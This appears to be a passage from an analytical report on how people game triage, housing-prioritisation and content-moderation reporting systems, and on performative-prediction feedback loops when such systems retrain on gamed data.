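Nobody seems to have measured how often people exaggerate in online, telephone or AI triage, but staff think it matters. In *Phone triage nurses' assessment of respiratory tract infections*, Norwegian nurses said in focus groups that their assessments depended heavily on whether callers exaggerated or underrated their symptoms. These were the nurses' own accounts, and nobody checked how often they had judged callers correctly.

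Gage and colleagues surveyed patients at 21 practices and received 14,401 responses. One patient wrote that routine appointments took weeks, so they booked urgent same-day ones for problems that weren't urgent, and felt guilty about it. The survey asked for general comments about the practice, so it can't show how many others did the same.

The closest thing to a measured rate of exaggeration comes from four American orthopaedic clinics, where patients were already seeing a doctor. In *Patient symptom exaggeration is associated with communication effectiveness and trust*, Sarwar, Crijns and colleagues (2022) asked 132 patients three questions about whether exaggerating would help. Half answered about themselves, and half about the average person. In the first group, 15% saw some benefit in exaggerating, compared with 38% in the second. People may think worse of others than of themselves,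 or may be reluctant to admit what they do.

Neither figure measures how often patients exaggerate. One question asked patients whether the doctor would have taken them more seriously if they had rated their pain higher, and a patient who had rated it honestly could still say yes. Sarwar and colleagues also found that patients who saw more benefit in exaggerating trusted their doctor less, and they suggest that doctors treat exaggeration as a sign that a patient doesn't feel heard. This is kinder than discounting what the patient reports and may well work better, but the evidence is thin. The low trust scores came from only three patients, those who agreed with at least two of the questions about themselves.

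Understating symptoms may be more common than exaggerating them. *The Truth About Lying To Medical Professionals* (Sharma and Dix, 2024), written for the online pharmacy MedExpress, describes a British survey in which 38% of people said they would play down their pain to a doctor and 16% said they would exaggerate it. The company doesn't give the number of people surveyed, and it sells treatment to people who would rather not see a doctor, so the figures are only a rough guide. Developments Today's *AI Triage Has a Human Bottleneck* describes an experiment in which people reported their symptoms less fully to an AI than to a doctor. If real patients do the same, an AI triage system that corrected for exaggeration could be correcting in the wrong direction.

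A better study would compare what patients enter on a triage form with what they tell a doctor once they have an appointment and nothing more to gain. Even then, some answers would differ because symptoms change or because a doctor asks better questions.

### Ranking homeless people for housing

Social services face the same problem when they ration housing. Many American cities have ranked homeless people with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire which covers matters such as mental health, emergency hospital visits and how long someone has been homeless. People with more signs of vulnerability get higher priority. *Recordkeeping, logistics, and translation* describes how the federal government has pushed separate shelters and charities into local networks that collect the same data, so one set of answers can matter a great deal.

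Clients have a reason to exaggerate because a high score can lead to a home, and caseworkers who know the scoring could coach them. But to score highly, clients have to tell a stranger about drug use, time in jail or violence they have suffered, and many have good reasons not to.

Rice and Young (2025), in *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science*, describe a three-year project to revise the questionnaire in Los Angeles. They don't report any coaching. Their advisers, who included people who had been homeless and people who worked with homeless clients, worried about under-reporting. They believed that Black clients, women, and gay and transgender clients in particular distrusted the interview and were hiding drug use, jail time and victimisation. This was their judgement rather than a measured rate, but other studies also found signs of under-reporting.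 *Scoping review of the characteristics assessed by vulnerability indices* cites one in which no participant reported having HIV, which its researchers attributed to fear of disclosure.

The Los Angeles team linked 71,747 past assessments to records of hospital visits, psychiatric crises, arrests and deaths over the following two years, so they could choose questions by how well the answers predicted serious harm. The advisers rejected the computer's first list of nine questions because it left out important signs of drug use and mental illness. A list of 19 questions was 11% more accurate. It also reduced the team's measure of racial bias, which was based on how often the tool missed vulnerable people, from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients.

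The advisers also rewrote questions they thought were intrusive or unclear and helped train caseworkers to build trust, because better questions don't make clients more willing to answer them. A stricter cut-off would have made matters worse. Suppose clients need a score of 8 to get housing, and a client whose honest score is 9 hides two problems and scores 7. If the agency raises the cut-off to 10 to keep out people who exaggerate, that client is 3 points short instead of 1, while someone with an honest score of 8 who invents two problems still gets in.

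## False and coordinated reports in content moderation

Clients who exaggerate on a housing questionnaire are describing their own lives, but people who report a social media post are making a claim about somebody else, usually to get the post removed or the account suspended. Unlike a false escalation in customer service, a false report can therefore have a direct victim, who may lose a post, an account or an audience, and some people file false reports to cause that loss.

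A dishonest reporter gains less from reaching a human than a dishonest customer does. A false report will often fail if it reaches a careful moderator, who can see that the post breaks no rule. The reported user is at greater risk when the moderator is rushed, or when software acts on the report alone.

### How a report reaches a moderator

When someone reports a post on Facebook or Instagram, a human reviewer may never see it. If Meta's software can analyse the post by itself, it decides whether to act. Otherwise, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, automation sends the post to reviewers who know the language and subject, and ranks it against everything else they have to check. Posts related to terrorism or suicide are among those given priority.

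User reports used to matter more. Meta's reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless or only mildly harmful. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that by 2020 the company ranked reported posts together with those its own software had found, instead of simply taking reports in order of arrival. Reddit (2024) also uses automated tools to prioritise posts from both sources.

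The number of reports is not one of Meta's three ranking factors, but that number and the category the reporter picks could both influence the estimate of how likely a post is to break the rules.

A false category helps most if the platform accepts the reporter's choice without checking it. In the ranking formula from Meta's researchers, with the constant set at 1,000 as before, a mild violation (severity 1) with 200 expected views scores 1,200. If a reporter could raise the severity to 50 by choosing "terrorism" instead of "spam", the post would score 60,000 and rank above a mild violation with 50,000 expected views. Software that predicts severity from the post itself would remove most of this advantage, unless the reporter's choice sends the report to a different department.

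Honest people also pick the wrong category, so a wrong category is weak evidence of bad faith. Even professionals can find the choice difficult. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed staff at seven organisations that report illegal content professionally. One interviewee said that platforms now had so many reporting channels that it was difficult to choose the reason that would get a report routed correctly.

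### Reporting abuse as a copyright violation

Whether a platform acts on a report can depend on the channel used to submit it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They used AI to generate nude images of five fictional women, checked that the faces matched no real person, and posted each image ten times, spread over ten new accounts.

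The researchers posed as the women in the pictures and reported 25 of the posts as copyright violations and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. They filed a separate report for each post and watched the posts for three weeks.

| | Copyright notice | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | none removed |
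| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |

The two sets of reports differed slightly. The copyright notices were longer, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short one. They were also sent about a week later than the other reports. The 25 removals weren't fully independent, since X took down all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other. None of this seems likely to explain a result of 25 to 0.

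The posts' tiny audiences may partly explain why X didn't respond to the nudity reports. A queue that ranks posts by reach would put these near the bottom, so X might respond to a nudity report about a popular post. But the posts in the copyright group had just as few viewers and still came down in about a day. This suggests that X handles legal notices through a separate process, although the researchers couldn't see whether people or software handled either type of report.

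A woman who took such a picture herself normally owns the copyright, so she can honestly report it as a copyright violation and put her complaint in terms that X acts on. If somebody else took it, she would have to make a false legal claim. Even an honest report can be dangerous, because X gives her name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture, who may be her abuser.

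The audit also shows how a false notice might succeed. The reporters were invented people with randomly generated American addresses, yet X removed every picture and suspended all five accounts. Someone willing to sign a false legal statement could presumably try the same method to get a photographer's real work removed.

American law now gives victims a faster way to get intimate images removed. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that since 19 May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report or risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. Platforms must also remove identical copies, according to Indicator, an online publication that checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms. In an early test by Li and colleagues, reporting one copy of a picture on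 X had left the other copy up.

People can also use the new route to make false reports. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm, points out that the Act, unlike copyright law, gives the person who posted an image no process for contesting its removal or getting it restored. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove reported images before checking them. If regulators penalised one wrongful refusal in 100, each wrongful refusal would cost a platform $531 on average. If a wrongful removal cost it $50 in lost goodwill, the platform would save money by removing any reported image with more than about a 9% chance of being genuine abuse. These costs are invented, and a cheap, accurate way to check reports would change the result. Li told Hindi that mandatory fast removal risks "collateral damage".

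### Many accounts, one target

In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam for mass reporting, which means organised reporting of someone's posts to get the posts removed or the person suspended. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) covers six networks, and this was the only one that Meta removed for mass reporting. The network targeted activists who criticised Vietnam's government (Pearson, 2021, *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*, Reuters). Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* quotes Meta as saying that the network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts to submit hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints. Vietnam's government said the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" actors.

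In interviews by Sekwenz and colleagues from late 2025, one organisation described helping the owners of credible accounts recover them after other people had misused reporting tools to target them. It is hard to tell how common such attacks are. According to its *Security* page, Meta has taken down more than 200 hostile networks since 2017, but that total combines mass reporting with spying, covert influence and brigading, in which groups harass people or try to silence them.

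Repeated reports can work even if the platform never counts them, because each one may give a moderator another chance to make a mistake. If moderators wrongly remove 2% of the harmless posts they see, and each of 100 reports leads to a separate review, the chance that at least one review leads to removal is 87%. This assumes the mistakes are independent. Moderators who follow the same rules will tend to get the same posts wrong, so the true figure would be lower.

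The obvious defence is to review the post once and apply the decision to all 100 reports, which brings the chance of a wrongful removal back to 2%. In 2020, Facebook used automation to keep its staff from reviewing the same thing repeatedly. But attackers can instead report 100 different posts by the same person. Each post then needs its own review, and the platform removes two harmless posts on average.

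Merging duplicate reports also throws away information. If 100 strangers separately report a scam, their reports are much stronger evidence than a single report. To use that evidence safely, the platform has to know whether the reporters acted independently. Catching fake accounts isn't enough, because some of the accounts in the Vietnamese network were real.

Li and colleagues' audit varied the reporting channel but filed only one report per post, so it can't show how much the number of reports matters. A similar audit could report some harmless test posts once, others ten times and others 100 times, then compare how quickly the platform reviewed each group and how many posts it removed.

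### False reports of suicide risk

Some reports are meant to help the person they are about. In March 2020 Reddit announced that users could report somebody who might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. CHC's *Reddit Teams Up With Crisis Text Line to Support Users* describes the aim as connecting that person with a counsellor at Crisis Text Line. Reddit sends the reported person a private message with links to support.

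People soon used the feature to harass each other. According to Know Your Meme, an encyclopaedia of internet culture, the trick became known in early 2022, and recipients took the message as a taunt, much like being told to harm themselves. The sender never has to write anything abusive. Users discussed the practice in K-pop and basketball fan communities, among others.

In May 2024 many more users complained of receiving these messages. According to Know Your Meme, some suspected a bot because people in certain popular communities seemed to get a message almost as soon as they commented. This was a guess, and the complaints don't show how many of the reports were false.

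These false reports do harm through the automatic message, so they don't need to get past a moderator. They probably waste little of Crisis Text Line's time, because a counsellor becomes involved only if the recipient sends a text. But people who have received several of these messages as insults may ignore one sent because a friend is really worried.

Recipients can report the message as harassment, but that helps only after they have read it. Limiting the number of reports per account would slow down a bot, but wouldn't stop someone harassing a single user. Reddit could instead send the message only if the reported post sounded suicidal. That would block most of the harassment, but it would also miss people whose friends know something they haven't written down.

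### Trusting some reporters more than others

A platform can give more weight to people whose earlier reports were right. This helps against careless reporters and throwaway accounts, but the platform has to know which reports were right. In the X audit, if every unsuccessful report had been counted as false, the nudity reports would have scored 0 out of 25 and the copyright notices 25 out of 25, although the same five invented women sent both. Such scoring would have made it even harder for victims who had relied on X's own policy to get a response.

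People who report often can also build a reputation more easily. Someone reporting a post for the first time, after a first attack, has no record, while a patient attacker can earn a good one by reporting obvious spam.

Trusted flaggers are organisations whose reports get priority because of their expertise. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes a European Commission study that found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. The schemes often chose their members by reputation.

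The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), an EU law on online services, created an official trusted flagger status. National regulators award the status to organisations that can show expertise, independence from platforms and accurate reporting, and can withdraw it if the reports are poor. Under Article 22, which Prighter's *Trusted flaggers* reproduces, platforms must prioritise these organisations' notices and decide on them without undue delay. By 6 November 2026 there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries, according to Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026). They include child protection hotlines, fact-checkers, consumer groups and private anti-piracy firms.

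Trusted flaggers can't order a platform to remove anything. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) states that platforms remain responsible for checking whether the reported content is illegal. Two groups that defend free expression warn in their *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) that platforms may check trusted flaggers' notices less thoroughly than others. A false report from a trusted flagger could then do more damage than one from an ordinary user.

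On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public posts, seek trusted flagger status and be able to ask national authorities to order removals. A coalition of 28 rights organisations objected that platforms would treat Frontex's notices as orders. The Commission's draft guidelines advise against giving trusted flagger status to authorities that can order removals. The proposal may comply with the wording of that advice, because Frontex could only request orders, but a platform that received a notice from Frontex would know that an order could follow.

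Priority reporting isn't always fast, either. Sekwenz and colleagues' interviewees had to submit reports through forms with link limits. Meta's accepted 20 links at a time, while another platform's accepted ten and access expired after an hour. One organisation said platforms had responded better when it reported by email. Another had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Most had no extra money for the work. They also disagreed about whether to measure response times from when they sent a report or when the platform confirmed receipt, which makes it hard to establish whether they get priority at all. Only seven of the 46 organisations then registered took part, and those with complaints may have been more willing to be interviewed.

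Organisations that can't spare 200 hours may never apply, so some communities will have nobody whose reports get priority. Several civil society groups didn't know that platforms had special channels for urgent cases, according to Tech Policy Press' *More Questions Than Flags*.

### Suspending people who file baseless reports

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing notices, for a reasonable period, from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, according to Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*. Platforms must warn the person first and assess each case individually. The same rule covers people who frequently submit baseless complaints against a platform's decisions.

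This should stop one person who keeps filing false reports, but it is poorly suited to a coordinated campaign. If 1,000 accounts each file one false report, none has done so frequently. The word "manifestly" also protects reporters who exaggerate within reason. Someone who reports a rude joke as hate speech may be wrong, but not obviously enough for the platform to suspend them.

The more serious objection is that such rules could silence people who report often because they are often attacked. Suppose a heavily harassed woman reports 200 messages a month as abusive and is plainly mistaken about six of them, while a man files only two reports a month, both false, to annoy a rival. A platform that only counted baseless reports would suspend her first. The share of baseless reports is a better guide, at 3% for her and 100% for him, and a case-by-case assessment can take it into account.

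But the share is reliable only if the moderators decide correctly. If they don't recognise the insults that people use against her community, they may reject half her reports, and she will look like a nuisance. The European Network of Migrant Women's *Submission on the Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism under Article 22* (2026) identifies inconsistent recognition of illegal content as a problem in cases of violence against women. A platform should therefore have someone who understands the context review a rejected report before counting it as baseless.

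If 50 friends of a user report the same threat against her within an hour, their reports may look identical to a mass-reporting attack, which can also come from real accounts. But Sekwenz and colleagues cite research showing that people also use false reports to silence marginalised groups, so doing nothing about coordinated reports wouldn't protect those groups.

Merging the 50 reports does her little harm as long as someone competent reviews the threat promptly, because she needs only one correct decision. Suspending her right to report would leave her unable to flag the next threat, and if the platform also stopped processing her complaints, she couldn't use them to challenge the removal of her own posts.

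## What happens when the system retrains on gamed requests

A platform that wrongly rejects a harassed user's reports may also record them as baseless and use that record to train the software that ranks her next reports. Support desks and health services can create the same loop when they retrain their triage systems on recent requests to keep up with the way people write. People write partly in response to the system, so each new version learns from behaviour that the last one encouraged.

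In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it will later be trained and judged on. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published forecast would change the economy it described. Strategic classification is the special case in which people change the data by gaming the model. The data can also change without gaming. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road stops being the fastest.

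### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ (theta) stand for a model's settings, such as the weight it gives each phrase. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that people produce once the model is in use. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how wrong the model is about a single case, z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

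Since θ appears twice, a company can reduce the risk in two ways. It can predict the present data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first one produces. A company that retrains on those data gets the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when every model is judged on the data it produces. Stability is easier to check because the company needs data from only one model. To confirm that a model is optimal, the company would have to know how people would respond to every other model.

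Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal settings with two biased coins whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In a version with invented numbers, the first coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.25θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The second coin is the same with heads and tails swapped. The stable setting is θ = 0.267, where the model predicts 77% heads for the first coin and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The model's average squared error is 0.179. At the optimal setting, θ = 0.4, the model predicts 90% heads and the coin lands heads only 80% of the time, but the error is lower, at 0.170. The more extreme prediction makes the coin less random, which reduces the error by more than the 10-point miss adds to it. Retraining would undo this improvement, because the company would see 80% heads in the data and lower its prediction to match.

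The emotion model also had a stable solution, the fixed point where the company gave anger a weight of 0.68, and an optimal solution, the weight of 0.59 that minimised the company's loss.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The letters have different meanings from those in the emotion model, where β was the reward for anger and γ was gaming ability. Here they mean:

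- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the settings move by one unit, the data move by at most ε, measured as the average distance that cases would have to shift to turn the old data into the new.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, the data pin down the best settings firmly.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much a change in one case can alter the slope of the loss, and so how hard that case can pull on the settings.

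Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a support system sets its reference level of urgency to the average of last month's messages and gives priority to messages well above it. Users learn what now counts as normal and write more urgently, though their needs haven't changed, so the next month's average is 5 plus ε times the reference level. Repeated retraining settles if ε is below γ/β, where γ is the strong convexity of the loss and β is its smoothness. Choosing an average minimises squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so here ε must be below 1.

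| Reference level | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After one retraining | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 |
| After two | 6.56 | 8.75 | 15 |
| After three | 6.64 | 9.38 | 20 |
| In the long run | 6.67 | 10 | no limit |

On a scale from 0 to 10, the last column reaches the limit after one month. The middle column meets the condition, but an average of 10 means every message has the top score, so the system can no longer distinguish between them.

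The company might not notice, because the system seems to be getting more accurate. With ε at 0.5, the reference level misses the next month's average by 2.5 points at first, then by 1.25, then by 0.63. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never challenge them. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always achievable, however people respond, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. If the company instead left the reference level at 5, the average would be 7.5 every month, and the system would always look out of date, but its scores would be more useful.

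### When it doesn't

When customers respond more strongly to the weight the company gives to anger, retraining can make that weight alternate between high and low. This happens in the emotion model with the stakes tripled if the company learns each month how upset every customer really was and refits the weight. When the weight is high, customers exaggerate so much that anger becomes nearly worthless as a signal. The company cuts the weight, customers exaggerate less, and anger is informative again the next month. The weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. Even if the company always gets the average amount of help right, its loss over the two months averages about 3, three times what it would lose by ignoring emotion.

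Thresholds can violate the proof's assumption that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data. When a decision depends on a threshold, a tiny change in the model can flip the outcome for many people at once. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the restrictions in the early theorems "patently false in practice". Without those restrictions, a stable model may not exist.

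At the help desk with 75 slots, retraining can undo a threshold that works. A threshold of 8 keeps out every routine user, so the month's data contain honest scores of up to 6 and both honest and exaggerated scores of 8 or more. There are no scores in between, but only because the threshold was at 8. On those data, any threshold between 6 and 8 would have worked just as well, and a standard program that picks the midpoint would choose 7. That brings back 150 routine users, and urgent users get 30 slots instead of 75.

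Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose at random among several models. They prove that some mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced. Their method also needs few deployments, which matters because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The drawback for triage is that two patients who describe the same symptoms on the same day could get different answers.

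### When staff decisions teach the wrong lesson

In all these examples, the company learns the truth about each request, and only the requests are distorted. In practice, the company usually relies on staff to judge requests, and they may accept an exaggerated one because arguing takes longer than helping. If the system records this as a correct escalation, retraining makes it more likely to escalate exaggerated requests.

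Suppose 40 people who need a human use a certain phrase each month. Others who don't need a human learn the phrase and use it too. Staff let either 80% or only 20% of these exaggerated cases pass without comment.

| Exaggerated requests | Share that need a person | Recorded as correct if staff pass 80% | Recorded as correct if staff pass 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 40% | 88% | 52% |
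| 200 | 17% | 83% | 33% |
| 760 | 5% | 81% | 24% |

With lenient staff, the recorded precision can't fall below 80%, however many people exaggerate, so it now measures how seldom staff object. More data won't help, because every month's records have the same fault.

The records are also incomplete, because a company learns little about requests it turned away. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead retraining, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the model. In its example, adapted here to triage, everyone needs help, but 90% of people sound calm and 10% sound urgent. If the system escalates only the urgent-sounding requests, its records show that every escalation was justified, so retraining gives urgency as much weight as possible. With complete records, retraining would give urgency no weight.

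Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about the missing answers, within whatever limits the company can justify. They prove that this keeps the system within a bounded distance of the stable model, and in a lending simulation its results were close to those from complete records. The method doesn't address wrong answers that staff have confirmed.

To avoid both faults, a company needs a measure of need that doesn't depend on whether staff accepted the request. It can have someone independently check a random sample of requests, including ones the system refused. The checker shouldn't know the earlier decision, and should rely where possible on facts such as an account record or an examination. Finding urgent requests this way is slow. Even on its best day, the help desk turns away 925 requests, of which 25 are urgent, so checking 100 of them would find about three urgent ones.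 At Gartner's median of $13.50 for a contact with an employee, those 100 checks would cost $1,350.

Another measure is what happens to people later. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* used records of 1,495 people who answered the housing questionnaire between 2014 and 2016. Their total scores did not significantly predict whether they returned to homeless services. Petry, Hill and colleagues examined the same relationship with records from 16 American communities. Such checks are possible only where services keep shared records and can wait for the outcome. The Los Angeles team followed people for two years. If a support company waited that long, its customers would have learned new tricks by then.

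Later outcomes are also a flawed test of a prediction, because help is supposed to change them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American schools that predict which pupils are likely to drop out and then give them extra support. If the support works, the pupils graduate and the prediction looks wrong. Similarly, a housing score that sent the most vulnerable people to the best housing could appear useless. Evaluators therefore have to compare people who received similar help.

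### Evidence from systems in use

Nobody seems to have published month-by-month data on exaggeration in a triage system that keeps retraining. The best evidence comes from other scoring systems, and most of it concerns professionals and officials rather than people in distress.

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for members whose recorded diagnoses suggest higher costs, so insurers gain by recording more diagnoses. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that private-plan members had risk scores about 14% higher in 2024 than similar people in traditional Medicare. It projects that the gap will shrink to 10% in 2026, mainly because the government has phased in a new risk model that is less sensitive to differences in how diagnoses are recorded.

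The government also cuts every plan's scores by 5.9%, which leaves them about 4% too high on average. As with angry customers, a uniform cut can subtract the average exaggeration but not the differences in gaming ability. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that inflated their scores by less than the cut, while eight organisations had scores averaging more than 20% above traditional Medicare.

MedPAC can't say how much of the gap comes from fraud and how much from more thorough record-keeping. The size of the gap is also in dispute. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that put the gap at only 1.5% to 2%. Both sides can compare against traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to record every diagnosis. A triage service rarely has a comparison group of users with nothing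 to gain from sounding urgent.

Heart transplants are closer to triage. In 2018 the United States changed its rules for ranking patients on the waiting list, giving more priority to those on certain mechanical devices. *Practice changes at US transplant centers* applied the new rules to earlier candidates to estimate how many would fall into each priority group. After the change, the share of candidates in the second-highest group was 14 percentage points higher than expected. Listings with balloon pumps rose by 4 points, and listings by exception, where a centre argues that a patient deserves more priority than the rules give, rose by 12. *The New Heart Allocation Policy Has Increased Listing by Exception* found that exceptions among transplant recipients rose from 6.5% to 31.9%, although the earlier figure counts exceptions only at the old top status and the later one covers four statuses.

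A researcher on the University of Michigan's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?* said that a rise of up to fivefold in the use of some pumps "may reflect gaming". If so, the doctors did more than choose stronger words, because a patient has to undergo a procedure to get the pump.

Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide who could receive benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found a sudden break in the scores at the eligibility threshold, which appeared when local officials received the scoring formula. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

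Facebook's news feed is an example of a system that rewarded emotion. Its ranking gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning their posts towards outrage, which increased comments and reactions and therefore reach, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook* recounts. Some European parties told the company that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021). This is the feedback loop, but the evidence is internal memos and the parties' own accounts, which don't measure how far the posts drifted.

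The Colombian and transplant studies each cover a single round, in which a rule changed and people responded. Only the Medicare case shows what happened after the authorities revised the model, and the gap appears to have narrowed in that case.

### Estimating how people will respond

A company that wants the optimal model has to know how people would respond to models it hasn't tried. If it already knows the form of the response, it may not need to experiment. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows how to estimate performative risk from data collected before deployment when the model shifts outcomes in a known, linear way. But a wrong assumption about the response can make the model perform worse, as Lv and colleagues found with classifiers designed for rational users.

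*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) compares the results of slightly different deployments and uses the differences to decide how to adjust the system, without assuming how people will respond. The support system in the drift example could similarly hold its reference level at 5 for one month and 6 for another. Messages would average 7.5 and then 8. Raising the reference level by 1 would therefore raise the average by 0.5, so ε is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 5 from 7.5 gives 5, the average that users would express if the reference level were 0.

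With 1,000 messages a month and a standard deviation of 2 points, the company could be fairly sure only that ε was between about 0.3 and 0.7. If it cautiously raised the level by 0.1 instead of 1, the margin of error would be ten times as wide, making the estimate useless. A month may also be too short, because a trick takes time to spread and an early estimate would understate how much users respond.

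*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) derives confidence regions for the stable model, which show how much of an apparent change could be due to chance. Its tests used synthetic data, partly synthetic education data, and a system that chooses which language model should answer a query. None of this work has been tried on people asking for help.

### Whether gaming can teach the system something

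Retraining on strategic behaviour isn't always harmful. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) argues that it can reveal which features affect the outcome. Suppose past data show that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success at university. If universities reward grades in admissions, applicants study harder and later do better, which confirms that grades matter. If they reward expensive cars instead, families rent them but their children do no better, so the link between cars and success weakens and the next model relies less on cars.

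In Bechavod and colleagues' model, each person sees the current formula and changes whichever feature raises their score most for the effort it takes. The institution periodically refits the formula to all the data it has collected, using ordinary regression. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the institution eventually recovers the true effect of each feature, under certain assumptions about the effort each change takes and about how the institution chooses between formulas that fit equally well. If applicants didn't change their features in response to the formula, the institution could never separate the effects of two features that always occurred together.

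Most of this doesn't carry over to distress. Bechavod and colleagues state that "deceitful manipulations" would not help, because faking a feature never changes the outcome, even when the feature matters. Crushing chest pain is an important sign of a heart attack, but if enough people falsely report it, the data will make it look as unimportant as an expensive car. Unless staff had confirmed most of the false cases, the system would correctly learn that the words had become less reliable, and would then give less priority to people who use them truthfully.

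Retraining could do more harm when customers change the problem itself to get faster help. If they let leaks spread, retraining would reinforce the priority given to spreading leaks, because those leaks do need faster help. Retraining is more useful when customers' extra effort helps solve the problem. If requests with photographs turn out to be quicker to solve, for example, the company learns to ask for photographs.

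## People in real need who are turned away

A triage system that learns to give strong words less weight, or raises its threshold to keep exaggerators out, can also shut out people who need help. When the help desk raised its threshold from 6 to 8, all 75 slots went to urgent users again, but 50 of those users had to exaggerate. Suppose 40% of the 50 can't or won't exaggerate, because they struggle with written English, don't know that tone matters, or think it's dishonest. The desk then turns away those 20 and serves 55 urgent users instead of 75.

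The other 20 slots stay empty, because lowering the threshold to fill them would bring back the routine users.

The higher threshold still helps urgent users as a whole. If 40% of routine users never exaggerate either, 90 urgent users and 180 routine ones pass a threshold of 6, and only about 25 of the urgent users get a slot. But an urgent user who scores 7 without exaggerating has a 28% chance of a slot at a threshold of 6 and no chance at 8.

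### Unequal costs

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this harm social burden. It is the average effort or expense that people who deserve acceptance would need to incur to get it, whether or not they actually do. At the help desk, urgent users would have to exaggerate by an average of 0.125 points to reach a threshold of 6 and 1.125 points, nine times as much, to reach 8. Milli and colleagues prove that once an institution has set the threshold that would work best if everyone were honest, it can't protect itself further against gaming without increasing this burden.

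They recommend a threshold between the one an institution would set if it ignored gaming and the one that best resists it. An aid agency responding to a natural disaster shouldn't demand much extra effort from people who have just lost everything, but aid that goes to someone who gamed the system isn't available to anyone else. They also suggest raising the threshold gradually, since people need time to learn how to meet it.

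The burden can be heavier for one group than another because exaggerating is harder for its members or because the system underrates their honest messages. If each added point is twice as hard for them to gain, the gap between their burden and everyone else's is 0.125 at a threshold of 6 and 1.125 at 8. If the system instead scores their urgent users one point too low, the gap is 0.375 at 6 and 0.875 at 8. Milli and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions about the difficulty of exaggerating, that raising the threshold never narrows the gap in either case.

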